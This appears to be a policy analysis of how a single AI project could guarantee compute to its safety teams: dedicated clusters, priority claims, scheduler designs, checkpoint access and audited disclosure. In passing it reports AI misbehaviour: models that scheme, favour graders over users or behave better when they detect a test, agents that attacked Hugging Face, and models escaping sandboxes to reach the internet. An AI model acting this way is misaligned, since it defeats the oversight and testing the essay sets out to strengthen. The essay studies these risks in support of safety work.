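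Paying for spare capacity isn't unusual. *inference-fleet-sim* also cites a reliability study that recommended having about 5% more H100s than needed, so that failures don't interrupt the work. A safety team has a similar reason to keep spare chips if it might need them suddenly and couldn't otherwise get them in time.

Suppose the safety teams keep 100 chips free for the four weeks before a release, in case a worrying result calls for urgent follow-up tests. Renting that capacity, 67,200 chip-hours, would cost about $100,000 to $470,000. If there is a 10% chance of needing the chips, the reserve is worth its cost when immediate access in that event is worth at least $1 million to $4.7 million. That seems easy to justify for a model that might have critical hacking ability, but it would be hard to justify for a routine benchmark that could wait a week.

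However, a priority claim could provide most of the same insurance while the chips do other work. In the 100-block pool, a day-long safety job at the front of the queue waits eight minutes, so keeping hardware idle is a poor way to avoid ordinary queues. Idle hardware makes more sense when a test needs so many chips that the pool would take too long to free them, or when a project's leaders might not honor the priority.

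The example gives a rough idea of how much the safety teams would need to trust the project to honor their priority. Their wait is 0.006 job lengths if the project always puts safety first and 0.68 if it puts safety last. If it put them last more than about a third of the time, they would wait longer on average in the pool than in their own cluster. That threshold assumes ordinary demand. In a shortage, jobs in last place might not run at all, so a much smaller chance of losing priority could justify a dedicated cluster.

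Idle chips are more clearly wasted if the safety teams have other work that could use them, such as interpretability experiments that can save a checkpoint and stop when an urgent test arrives. With such work, a safety cluster could stay fairly busy and still have chips ready within minutes, or the teams could lend chips out, provided they could reclaim them quickly. If chips stay idle for months, the teams probably lack staff or a model to study, and more hardware wouldn't fix either problem. The project's head would also have a good argument for taking the cluster in the next shortage.

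## Keeping up with new hardware and new models

Even a busy safety cluster loses value as the development teams get faster chips and build larger models. The safety teams have to keep adding hardware to keep their cluster in proportion to the project. They also need access to each new model, and owning chips doesn't entitle them to that access.

### How quickly a fixed cluster shrinks

If the safety teams' cluster starts with 20% of a project's compute and never grows, their share after t years is 20% ÷ gᵗ, where g is the factor by which the project's total compute grows each year.

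| Growth in total compute | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Triples every year | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| Doubles every six months | 5% | 1.3% | 0.3% |

The best evidence on actual growth comes from OpenAI, the only frontier company that has disclosed its computing capacity over time, measured in electrical power. That capacity roughly tripled each year, from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI's computing power grew faster, because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI measures it in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would do the same work. It roughly quadrupled each year, from 103,000 to 386,000 and then to about 1.7 million, though the last figure could be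 from 1.25 to 2.2 million.

The public evidence for 2026 is mostly about spending. In November, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimated that OpenAI's compute spending was tripling each year and Anthropic's was quadrupling. Spending is an imperfect guide to capacity because the price of compute also changes. Still, threefold or fourfold growth a year seems the best assumption for planning, which makes the lower two rows of the table the realistic ones.

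A cluster with a fifth of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2023 would have had 1.2% of the company's computing power two years later. It would still have used about 2% of the company's electricity, so a promise measured in megawatts would have hidden part of the decline. Counting chips has the same flaw, for a guaranteed share as well as a cluster, because the authority could deliver the right number of chips but choose old ones. According to a researcher on OpenAI's Superalignment team, most of the team's compute was in a cluster of old chips.

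Growth this fast may not last. The AI industry's capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI argues that greatly accelerating compute production would require dramatic economic changes. But a single project could also grow suddenly by absorbing companies. The five leading developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimates. A safety cluster with 20% of OpenAI's compute at that time would have had 5.7% of the compute in a project that merged all five.

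If a project's total compute quadruples every year, a safety cluster has to add three times its own size each year to keep a 20% share. Late deliveries also reduce its share. If total compute doubles every six months and the safety teams' new chips always arrive six months after everyone else's, the safety teams have only 10% of the total, even though they eventually receive every chip they were due.

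### What old machines can't hold

New models can also outgrow a cluster's memory. Chips have to hold a model's weights in fast memory to run it, and large models need several chips. A model with a trillion parameters (weights), stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes (GB). It doesn't fit on a node (a single server) with eight older chips such as H100s, which have 80 GB each, or 640 GB in total.

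Two such nodes hold 1,280 GB, which leaves 280 GB for the text the model is working on. The model then has to send data between nodes at every step, over slower links than those inside a node. A cluster of 200 old chips has 25 nodes, so it could run 12 copies at once. If the next model has five trillion parameters, each copy needs at least eight nodes, and the cluster can run three. The safety teams could store each parameter in half a byte to save memory, but this changes the model slightly, so they would not be testing quite the same system.

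Training a model takes much more memory than running it. A common method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, because it stores corrections and running averages along with the weights. A model with a trillion parameters would need about 16,000 GB, which would fill the memory of all 25 nodes and leave no room for the training text. Methods that train only a small add-on to the model need far less memory, but they can't reproduce everything that full training does.

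Newer chips ease the problem. Nvidia's B300 has 288 GB of memory, so one eight-chip node holds about 2,300 GB, more than enough for the trillion-parameter model. By January 2026 the B300 brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue and the H100 less than a tenth, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Large companies face a similar risk. Gan notes that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it may end up with leased or dedicated infrastructure poorly suited to its needs.

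Old chips are still good for a lot of safety work. Researchers can develop interpretability methods on small models and test new training techniques on them before anyone pays for a large run. When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in 2023, it wrote that researchers could study many of the problems of controlling superintelligence on the models available then. In August 2026, while its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold, OpenAI used smaller-scale training and evaluations to check its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment. Safety teams can also search transcripts of a large model's past behavior without running the model.

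Researchers need to confirm results from small models on large ones, though, and some behavior may appear only in the most capable systems. Retired development hardware would therefore be a useful addition to a safety allocation but could not adequately replace it. A safety team with only retired hardware would have to stop testing the newest models at about the time they became most dangerous.

### Why one checkpoint isn't enough

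A test result applies only to the checkpoint tested, and later training can make the model better or worse. Apollo Research tests models for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI found that models can increasingly favor what a grader prefers over what users ask for as reinforcement learning continues. A team that tested only a checkpoint from halfway through such a run would probably underestimate the problem in the finished model.

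Testing only the finished model may also miss scheming. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that a scheming model escapes detection only if it is good at judging when it can misbehave unnoticed and its reasoning is also too obscure for people to predict what it would do in other situations. An earlier checkpoint might have worse judgment or reasoning that is easier to follow. Later training could then hide the tendency to scheme without removing it.

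Apollo Research is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training, and says nobody has yet seen a scheming model emerge outside experiments. A stronger reason to test before the final checkpoint is that companies use models inside their own systems before release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so much earlier in development than a final-checkpoint test, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out, so no such test could have caught the attack. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has suggested testing at intervals across a model's life, for example when a model in training passes the previous best on general benchmarks, or when a released model gets new tools.

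Testing during training is also easier for a project's leaders to accept, because tests of intermediate checkpoints run alongside the training, while each day spent testing a finished model can delay the release by a day. A leader who would break a promise to avoid a delay has less reason to break a promise to allow tests during training. The tests still need chips, but the safety teams can spread the work over months and avoid some of the rush before a release.

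### What else safety teams need

When a model refuses to write a cyberattack, safety teams learn little about whether it could write one. They therefore need a version without refusal training or with its safeguards switched off. OpenAI has reported that UK AISI tested its models for this ability with the cyber classifiers (filters that catch hacking requests) disabled.

They also need access to the model's internals. Some models can tell a test from real use and behave better in the test, which makes results based only on outputs less reliable. Apollo Research argues that this makes internal access necessary, and Tlaie and Farrell (2025) likewise argue in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* that evaluators have to understand internals to uncover hidden risks.

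A safety team with the right to fine-tune a model, meaning to train it a little further, can investigate different questions. It might find that a few hours of training remove the safeguards, or that a model that did badly on a dangerous task does well after a little training, which could mean that the model had deliberately underperformed.

Checkpoints don't show how developers reacted to problems. Developers might notice alarming passages in a model's written reasoning and respond by training it on nicer-looking reasoning. Each correction may be sensible, but Apollo Research warns that after enough of them the developers have in effect trained the model to produce reasoning that looks good. A safety team would need a record of these decisions to know how far to trust the model's reasoning. It would also need advance notice of each new training run, so that it can write tests and book chips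 before the first checkpoint exists.

### What testers have received so far

In 2025, outside testers sometimes got early access to models. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies on safety, that it gave testers early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final release candidates. It worked with the US and UK government institutes and three independent groups. OpenAI again gave outside testers secure access to early checkpoints for GPT-5. But *Evaluation Awareness*, by the US think tank IAPS, says that outside evaluators, including the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, lack the time and model access to test rigorously.

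Evaluators got deeper access in the autumn of 2026. After the attack on Hugging Face, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. In November the company announced agreements with four organizations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects the terms.

| Organization | What it examines | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers | Six staff for four months; selected models, training checkpoints, relevant training data and records of interventions |
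| METR, which studies the risks of AI agents | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only |
| Goodfire, an interpretability company | What happens inside models during training | Model internals, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers |

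This is much more access than a few days with a finished model, but less than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the access is not "employee-like". Transluce's staff can read the models' raw reasoning and ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves the staff, supplies the devices and pays for the compute. Transluce can take disagreements to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

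Apollo's head of research said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one ..." (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that such assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

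The four organizations are outsiders, and a company has reasons to keep secrets from them that wouldn't apply to its own staff, so safety teams inside a single project would probably get more access. Still, the agreements are good evidence of what happens when the developer decides on access. None of the four has to find its own chips for this work, and their complaints are about which models, records and people they can reach.

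The time available for testing also depends on when the safety teams get access to the model. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic has introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve future ones. A single project could use a wait like this to run tests. Tests that take 33,600 chip-hours would need 100 chips for the full 14 days, but 350 if the safety teams received the model with only four days left. A team with its own 200 chips would have enough hardware for the full window, but because the model arrived late, it would finish only a little over half the tests.

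A longer delay gives safety teams more time to catch up. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic has pushed back the pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January and moved more than 100 technical staff away from work such as pretraining and reinforcement learning, some of them to alignment. Without people who built the newest systems, a separate safety operation would have to learn how to run and modify them.

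The research organization GovAI recommends continuous assessments, and its *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests detailed reports at least every quarter. A project's own safety teams would benefit more from a standing right to each new checkpoint than from a new agreement for each model, because they could start work without negotiating.

### Another copy to steal

A dedicated cluster that tests the newest model usually needs a copy of its weights, which gives thieves a second place to steal them from. If the main cluster has a 2% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, a second site with the same independent risk raises the total chance of theft to about 4%. If the second site's risk is 6% because security staff give it less attention, the total is almost 8%.

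Current security is a reason to worry about this. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* that reviews cited by the Financial Times put both companies at or just below level 3 of 5 on a scale from the research institute RAND. Level 3 should keep out criminal gangs but not skilled government hackers. A single national project would be an obvious target for them. Safety teams most need model versions with the refusals removed, which are also the versions a thief could use most easily.

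The model itself might escape its environment. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that its models had reached the public internet during cybersecurity tests run by outside organizations. UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access to make its tests realistic, but the security company Irregular had intended its tests to be isolated. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that a model in development may not have finished its safety training, which makes early checkpoints a particular worry. OpenAI's own models, acting as attackers, found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet. A safety cluster would need defenses as good as the main cluster's, and engineers to keep updating them.

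Testing inside the main cluster avoids the extra copy and, according to GovAI, allows deeper access under stronger security controls. For outside assessors, Apollo Research suggests that the developer run the machines and limit how fast data can leave them. At one megabit per second, copying 1,000 GB of weights would take about three months. The limit would not protect secrets that fit in a few sentences, such as a new training method, but safety staff inside a single project would probably know many of those anyway.

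The drawback is that the people who run the main cluster control the safety teams' access. They could delay an account, limit a team to one model, or watch the tests as they run. They might also restrict access because they sincerely but wrongly believe security requires it. A safety team would find this hard to dispute because the evidence would often be secret.

Putting the safety cluster in the same building, behind the same defenses, would remove much of the extra risk. The weights would never cross an outside network, and the same guards and security engineers could protect both clusters. The safety teams could keep their own administrators, though each one would be another person who could leak the model.

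### Chips without models

A project can decide separately whether a safety team owns chips and which models it may run. One team could own 200 chips but have no right to use the newest checkpoint, while another could own none but have a legal right to run any checkpoint on the development teams' machines.

A safety team with a dedicated cluster but no right to access the project's models could still study models whose weights are public. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best of these was about six or seven months behind the leading closed models on a measure of hacking ability. Methods developed on public models may carry over to the project's own. But the gap could widen if the project kept all its work secret and no one else in its territory built frontier models. Studying public models also wouldn't reveal a flaw that came from the project's own training data, and the cluster would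 be nearly useless for testing the project's models before release.

Conversely, a team with permission to run every checkpoint but no guaranteed compute would have to wait for a turn on the development teams' machines. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

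For a project's testers, a firm right to access each checkpoint, with a modest share of the pool, seems better than a large cluster without that right. The choice is closer for long-term alignment research, because much of that work can use smaller or older models.

One advantage of owning a cluster is that, once the model arrives, a safety team with a full copy of the weights can inspect the model's internals and fine-tune it without asking permission each time. A team that reaches the model through an interface can do only what the interface allows. A project that refuses to let the weights leave its main cluster should therefore have to give safety teams the same abilities there. Security concerns could then justify limiting where the teams test a model, but not stopping the tests.

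## Arrangements that combine ownership and sharing

A project can combine a dedicated cluster with a common pool. It can give the safety teams some chips of their own, let others borrow those chips when they are idle, and give the teams a priority claim on the pool for busy weeks. This works only if chips from the pool are as usable as the teams' own, and if the teams can get lent chips back in time.

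### When a quota is worse than a private cluster

A team with eight free chips in its quota still has to wait to start an eight-chip job if the job must run inside one server and the free chips are spread across several. This example comes from *HiveDScheduler*, the documentation for a scheduler called HiveD.

A job that does start may run slowly. *HiveD* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2020), a paper by the scheduler's designers at Microsoft and two universities, reports that a job runs 40% slower if its GPUs are under different switches in one server and five times slower if they are in different servers. The table applies these figures to a job that takes 10 hours on two GPUs under the same switch. It assumes that "40% slower" means 60% of full speed.

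| Where the two GPUs are | Running time | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Under the same switch | 10 hours | 20 |
| Under different switches in one server | About 17 hours | 33 |
| In different servers | 50 hours | 100 |

Two GPUs count against a quota in every case. A chip-time budget would be even worse for the team, since it would deduct 100 GPU-hours for work that should take 20.

Other teams can cause this fragmentation while staying within their quotas, because their small jobs can take a few chips in each of many servers. In tests of three existing schedulers, Zhao and colleagues found that some jobs waited up to 1,000 minutes longer than they would have in a private cluster the size of the team's quota. In a simulation under heavy load, the extra wait exceeded 8,000 minutes, or more than five days.

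Teams that would wait less on their own clusters have a good reason to leave a shared pool, and Zhao and colleagues reported that real users were going back to private clusters. When they simulated the departure of all such teams, two large teams with 37% of the total quota left, and the other nine then waited significantly longer. If a single project's safety teams leave its pool because it serves them badly, the development teams may be worse off too.

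### Reserving connected chips

HiveD lets a team reserve groups of connected GPUs, called cells. A cell can be one GPU, two GPUs under one switch, four attached to one CPU, eight in a server, or a rack of servers. A team's cells make up a virtual private cluster, which the team can manage with any scheduler.

A cell isn't tied to a particular machine until a job needs it. HiveD then looks for a free group of the right size, or splits a larger one if there is none. If a team needs one GPU and the only free hardware is an eight-GPU server, HiveD splits the server into two groups of four, one of those into two pairs, and one pair into single GPUs. The team gets one GPU, which leaves groups of four, two and one. The next one-GPU job takes the leftover single, so the group of four stays whole for a larger job. As jobs end, HiveD merges the pieces again.

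Zhao and colleagues proved that this method can satisfy any request within a team's reservation, as long as all the promised cells initially fit on the hardware. HiveD can also avoid faulty machines because it chooses the machine late, whereas a team with fixed machines would need spares.

HiveD lends unused chips to low-priority jobs and stops those jobs when the team that reserved the chips needs them. It first looks for chips that no low-priority job is using, to reduce interruptions.

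On a 96-GPU cluster, HiveD removed the extra waits under all three schedulers. Teams also waited much less than they would have in private clusters, because they could use one another's idle chips. HiveD also removed the extra waits in a simulation based on two months of records from a 2,232-GPU cluster with 11 teams. By then Microsoft had been using it for over a year on more than 1,000 GPUs. This is good evidence that a pool can match a private cluster technically, though the tests predate the training runs that now occupy many thousands of chips.

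A cell can also specify the type of chip. A safety team that had reserved the newest chips couldn't end up on the project's oldest machines, as OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly did.

### Deciding when to recall lent chips

Newer schedulers are designed to lend more chips without weakening anyone's guarantee. *DeepShare* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts with a university cluster of 219 GPUs that gave each group a fixed monthly quota. Over one week, the GPUs ran at about 20% of their computing capacity, while short jobs waited a median of 47 minutes. Groups used up their quotas in bursts, and their chips then sat idle until the next burst.

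DeepShare, the scheduler they built, continually scores how well it is meeting each team's guarantee:

score = guaranteed chips in use ÷ the smaller of the team's quota and its guaranteed demand

DeepShare first serves the team with the lowest score, which is the number of chips the team has divided by its request or its quota, whichever is smaller. A safety team with a quota of 200 chips that asks for 150 and has 120 scores 0.8. If it asks for 400 and has 200, it scores 1, so it can't move up the queue by asking for more than its quota. Teams can also borrow idle chips, by default up to twice their quota, for jobs that the scheduler may stop. When reclaiming those chips, the scheduler tries not to stop jobs that are nearly finished or that it has often interrupted.

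On a 16-GPU test cluster, teams scored at least 0.95 in 93% of checks. In a simulation of a larger cluster, guaranteed demand exceeded capacity in about 8% of peak-hour checks, and the lowest score then fell to 0.72. Guaranteed jobs waited 14% longer than usual, while the wait for borrowers' jobs roughly doubled.

Wang and colleagues also tested DeepShare without the score. The proportion of checks that met the target fell from about 92% to 66%, but the GPUs stayed about as busy or became slightly busier. A project that judged its scheduler by GPU use wouldn't notice that its teams had lost their guarantees.

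These results are weak evidence about large safety tests, because no job on the test cluster needed more than four GPUs. The score also doesn't account for the age of the chips or how they are connected. A team with no guaranteed demand automatically scores 1, so a safety team that had stopped asking for chips because it expected a refusal would appear to have all the chips it needed.

### A weather center that lends its spare capacity

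The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organization with 23 member states, produces global forecasts four times a day on computers that it also uses for research. Forecasts get 25% of the computing power, ECMWF's own research 50% and the member states 25% (ECMWF, 2022), the same split as on an earlier system (Treiber, 2014). ECMWF expected its current system to be about five times as powerful as the one it replaced (Hawkins and Weger, *HPC2020*, 2020), so a fixed percentage brought each group a large increase.

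ECMWF's *Guidelines on Distribution of Computer Resources* (2025), adopted by its council of member states, entitle the members to at least 25% of the supercomputer, including its GPUs. Under a separate rule, ECMWF keeps half of the GPUs it bought for machine learning in 2024, a quarter go to the members' own work and a quarter go to a pilot project for the members. ECMWF therefore can't give members their share in old processors alone.

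Other ECMWF rules would suit safety teams badly. Member states should spread their use evenly over the year, and when the system is very busy, ECMWF may limit a state to twice its monthly share. A safety team that needed three times its usual compute before a release would hit that limit. Under ECMWF's *Guidelines for the Handling of Applications from Member States for Computer Time* (2026), staff also ask certain research projects to give up any large surplus they expect to have on 30 June. A safety team saving compute for an autumn release could lose it under a similar rule.

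ECMWF's system has four self-sufficient clusters with 7,680 nodes for large jobs, according to its *Supercomputer facility*. Treiber (2024), in *ECMWF Bologna Data Centre's High-Performance-Computing Facility*, explains that the forecasts run across two clusters that they share with research. At their peak they must fit within two clusters, so they can use up to about half the system at once, though their overall share is a quarter. A safety allocation could similarly have a modest average and a much higher ceiling.

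The same design lets ECMWF run the forecasts on other clusters if one fails, while research waits. In 2014, when there were two clusters, the backup ran research until it was needed, and operators could move the forecasts to it by changing one setting. Hawkins and Weger add that forecasts have separate file systems, so research jobs can't slow them down by overloading the disks. During 4.5 hours of network maintenance in March 2024, ECMWF held back users' jobs while time-critical work continued.

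ECMWF has usually recalled capacity by holding back new research jobs rather than stopping running ones. *Time-Critical Scheduling on a Well Utilised HPC System at ECMWF Using Loadleveler* (Holt, 2005) describes a system of 936 processors. Forecasts needed all of them for about 90 minutes twice a day. A filter added a requirement to every research job to hold one software license per processor, so researchers couldn't leave it out.

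To free 256 processors for its forecast, ECMWF cut the number of licenses from 936 to 680 ahead of time. Running jobs continued, but no new research job could start until fewer than 680 licenses were in use. The forecast needed no license, so it could take the processors as they came free.

This requires knowing when jobs will end. ECMWF expected at least 95% of the forecast jobs in a research experiment to finish within 1% of their usual time. It aimed to finish each day's forecasts within 15 minutes of the best possible time, with about 96% of nodes occupied. Under an older method, operators had blocked whole categories of jobs by hand, which often left nodes idle unnecessarily. In 2014, the cluster that ran the forecasts was usually more than 95% allocated, even with reservations. According to *Slurm Batch System on HPCF and ECS* (Shtivelman, 2025), ECMWF now limits ordinary batch jobs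 on the supercomputer to two days. This also limits how long a recall can take.

A single AI project couldn't rely on waiting for chips to become free, because a training run may hold thousands of them for months. Its safety tests would be less predictable than forecasts, and fewer people would notice a late one. ECMWF's researchers are trying to improve the forecasts that interrupt their work, so they probably resent the interruptions less than a development team would resent a test that might delay its release. ECMWF's example is good evidence that an organization can lend computing power and recall it promptly while leaving very little hardware idle, but weak evidence that development teams would accept a recall before a release.

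### A sample agreement for 10,000 chips

The agreement below guarantees safety teams an average of 20% of a project's 10,000 chips, excluding monitoring. Half of that share is hardware they own, and the other half is a priority claim on the remaining 9,000 chips. The numbers are illustrative.

| Term | Rule |
|---|---|
| Owned floor | 1,000 chips that the safety teams control |
| Priority claim | 90,000 chip-days from the pool every 90 days, with at most 3,000 chips at a time |
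| Connections | Claimed chips come in connected blocks of at least 500 |
| Recall time | 15 minutes for chips lent from the floor; for claimed chips, the booked date or 24 hours after an unbooked request |
| Chip generation | At least as large a proportion of the newest chips as in the whole project |
| Growth | The floor and the claim each stay at 10% of the project's current computing power |

The floor is for steady work that leaders would find easy to postpone, such as long interpretability studies. It is only slightly larger than the safety teams' usual needs, so few of its chips sit idle. The priority claim on the shared pool is for bursts of demand. Even when the pool is full, a small job at the front of the queue waits only minutes, so owning more hardware would add little in ordinary weeks.

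Some universities already use parts of such an arrangement. According to TU Delft's *Quality of Service (QoS)*, chips that a research group paid for belong to the general pool, but the cluster also has separate partitions that give priority on certain machines. WashU's *Slurm Reservations on Compute2 Available Now* (2026) announced that researchers could book machines for a fixed period before a deadline.

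The growth rule also has to cover late deliveries. If the project expands to 15,000 equally powerful chips, the floor should rise to 1,500. Until the extra 500 arrive, the safety teams would get 500 chips from the pool on the same terms as their own, and these would not count against their priority claim. The agreement would also need to give them a right to each new checkpoint.

In an ordinary week, the safety teams need 800 of their 1,000 chips and lend the other 200 to development jobs that can stop at short notice. On Wednesday a new checkpoint arrives, and for two days they need 1,300. They recall the 200 chips and take another 300 that are idle in the pool, so they don't use their priority claim. The development teams still get the 200 chips for five days, or 1,000 chip-days. If their jobs save their progress every half hour, even a recall without warning would lose an average of 15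 minutes' work on each chip, or about two chip-days in total.

Suppose a release is two weeks away. The development teams want 11,000 chips, and the safety teams want 3,500 for tests that will take 49,000 chip-days. The safety teams have 1,000 chips and claim 2,500 more, which leaves 6,500 for development. The table compares this arrangement with other ways to promise 20%.

| Arrangement | Chips for safety | Days to finish the tests |
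|---|---|---|
| Dedicated cluster | 2,000 | 24.5 |
| Plain quota | 2,000, perhaps badly connected | 24.5 or more |
| Sample agreement, if the project honors the claim | 3,500 | 14 |
| Sample agreement, if the project refuses the claim | 1,000 | 49 |

The safety teams should book the chips in advance. If they wait until the tests are ready, they may have only their own 1,000 chips for the first day and finish about 17 hours late. The burst uses 35,000 of the 90,000 chip-days in their claim, so they can run at most two bursts of this size in a quarter. Because the claim is limited, the development teams know the most computing power they can lose.

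As the last row of the table shows, the smaller floor lets the safety teams finish only 29% of the tests before the release if the project refuses their claim, compared with 57% in a dedicated cluster of 2,000 chips. On average, the sample agreement still gets more testing done than the dedicated cluster if the chance of refusal is below 60%. But leaders may be most tempted to refuse when a test is likely to have bad results, so safety teams that distrust their leaders should ask for a larger floor and accept a smaller claim.

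### Problems with lending and recall

Borrowers can come to depend on lent chips. If the development teams have 200 extra chips almost every week for a year, they will probably start scheduling work on them, and a recall will feel like a cut. At ECMWF, researchers lost the whole system twice a day under the arrangement Holt describes, so they could hardly have planned on keeping it. To prevent this dependence, safety teams could recall their chips at random once or twice a month, even when they don't need them. This would disrupt little work and would also test whether the recall works.

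Development teams may also resist a recall, particularly before a release, and some rules make this easy. When a reservation starts at TU Delft, jobs already on the reserved machines continue until they finish. In an AI project, a rule like that would let a training run keep the safety teams off their machines for weeks. The scheduler should therefore stop borrowers' jobs automatically, without anyone's approval.

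Stopping a small job causes little delay. According to the slides for *Salus*, a system for sharing GPUs, stopping a job and restarting it from a checkpoint takes roughly 10 to 100 seconds, but today's largest models presumably take longer. The main training run should therefore never borrow from the safety teams' floor. Under the sample agreement, it would have up to 24 hours to save its progress and restart on fewer chips when the safety teams made a claim on the pool.

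The most serious problem is that an administrator can change a software reservation. According to SchedMD's *Advanced Resource Reservation Guide*, only the computer's all-powerful "root" account and the scheduler's own administrative account can create, change or delete a reservation in Slurm, the scheduler ECMWF uses. SchedMD adds that both can also use every reservation, even one that would normally exclude them. In the system Holt describes, raising one number from 680 back to 936 would have let research jobs take the processors reserved for a forecast. HiveD's mathematical guarantee has the same weakness, because it covers only the cells assigned to a team, and an administrator could assign fewer.

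The safety teams can protect their guaranteed minimum of computing power by running their own scheduler. The weather centre ECMWF has a separate scheduler in each of its four clusters and can send jobs from one cluster to another during an outage. A single project could similarly let the shared pool send stoppable jobs to the safety cluster. The safety teams' administrators would decide when to stop those jobs, so the people running the pool could not prevent the teams from reclaiming their machines.

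This wouldn't protect the priority claim, because the pool's administrators would still control the other 9,000 chips. The project could require a second person, from outside the development teams, to approve any change to the claim's settings. It would also need outside audits to catch unapproved changes.

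## Measuring and enforcing the allocation in a single project

An outside auditor can catch a broken promise only if the promise defines what to count. "Twenty percent of compute for safety" leaves open the unit, the total, the period, the treatment of idle chips, and which work counts as safety. Anthropic has called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. That is probably true of the number of chips, but how people use them is harder to check. Gan notes that Anthropic's prospectus describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool". In such a pool, the same chip can run a safety test in the morning and a capability experiment in the afternoon.

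### What a promise has to define

Chip-hours are a poor unit when the chips differ. Suppose a project has 8,000 old chips and 2,000 new ones, and each new chip does the work of four old ones. The project then has the equivalent of 16,000 old chips, and a 20% share is worth 3,200. If the authority rates a new chip at only two old ones, the total drops to 12,000, and 2,400 old chips are enough to meet the 20% commitment on paper. The safety teams would then have 15% of the real capacity instead of the promised 20%.

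There is no single correct conversion ratio, because a new chip may speed up training much more than it speeds up running a model. Counting mathematical operations doesn't provide one either. The forum post *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that one "operation" means different things on different chips. On an accelerator from FuriosaAI, for example, an operation does more computing per unit of data than it does on an ordinary GPU. The simplest solution is to give the safety teams 20% of each type of chip, which requires no conversion. If that would scatter their chips too widely, the project could set the ratios by timing the safety teams' usual jobs on each type.

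How a single project counts its total computing power matters as much as the unit it uses. It would have to include rented chips as well as its own, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) does for AI companies, and specify which uses belong in the total.

Dean and Larsen illustrate their proposal for the AI Futures Project with an imaginary company, which shows how much this matters. Capability research takes 64% of its compute, other research 4%, and classifiers that check for misuse another 4%. Serving customers takes 19%, and a further 2% goes to customer use that feeds back into training. The last 7% is idle. If all of the "other research" is safety research, the company could report any of these figures:

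| What the company counts as safety | What it counts as the total | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Other research | All compute | 4% |
| Other research | All compute except idle chips | 4.3% |
| Other research | All research compute | 5.9% |
| Other research and classifiers | All compute | 8% |
| Other research and classifiers | Research and classifier compute | 11% |

The measurement period matters because a quarterly average can hide a shortage in the weeks before a release. Reports every two weeks would show the shortage, but also ordinary variation. The project should therefore promise both a quarterly average and a minimum for any two weeks in which the safety teams have jobs waiting.

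Dean and Larsen's definition of idle compute includes spare machines, downtime and new racks that haven't started work. In their imaginary company, this category is almost twice as large as all research outside capabilities, so a project could meet a small promise by crediting idle chips to its safety teams, without giving them anything. A reasonable rule would count an idle chip as delivered only if the safety teams could have started a job on it and chose not to, which would exclude broken chips and unfinished racks.

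### How verified disclosure would work

Dean and Larsen's scheme is for competing companies, but most of it would also suit a single project. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) writes that an auditor has to confirm both that the compute it can see is being used as the company reports and that the company has no other compute.

The company records every job in a database, with the type of chip, the chip-hours and the dates. For a research job, it adds the owner, the code, the datasets, and links to any AI agent that started the job or was started by it. For a monitoring job, it adds a link to the work being monitored. In a single project, that link would let an auditor count monitoring against the allocations of the teams whose work requires it rather than against the safety share.

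A log doesn't show what a job is for. In Dean and Larsen's sample database, one research job used 12,400 GPU-hours to run a file called evals.py on data called rl-envs-v2. The job could be a safety test or a search for better training tasks. Some entries also lack a transcript, because companies promise certain customers not to keep their data. A government project would have a similar gap if some of its work was too secret for the auditor to read.

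The company converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and publishes the ratios. An outsider could then notice if the company undervalued its newest chips.

**Classification.** AI systems and people sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. Capability work includes anything that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. It covers experiments on algorithms, producing and filtering training data, training stronger models, and using AI agents for any of these. Dean and Larsen admit that they can't define the category precisely and that it has many edge cases.

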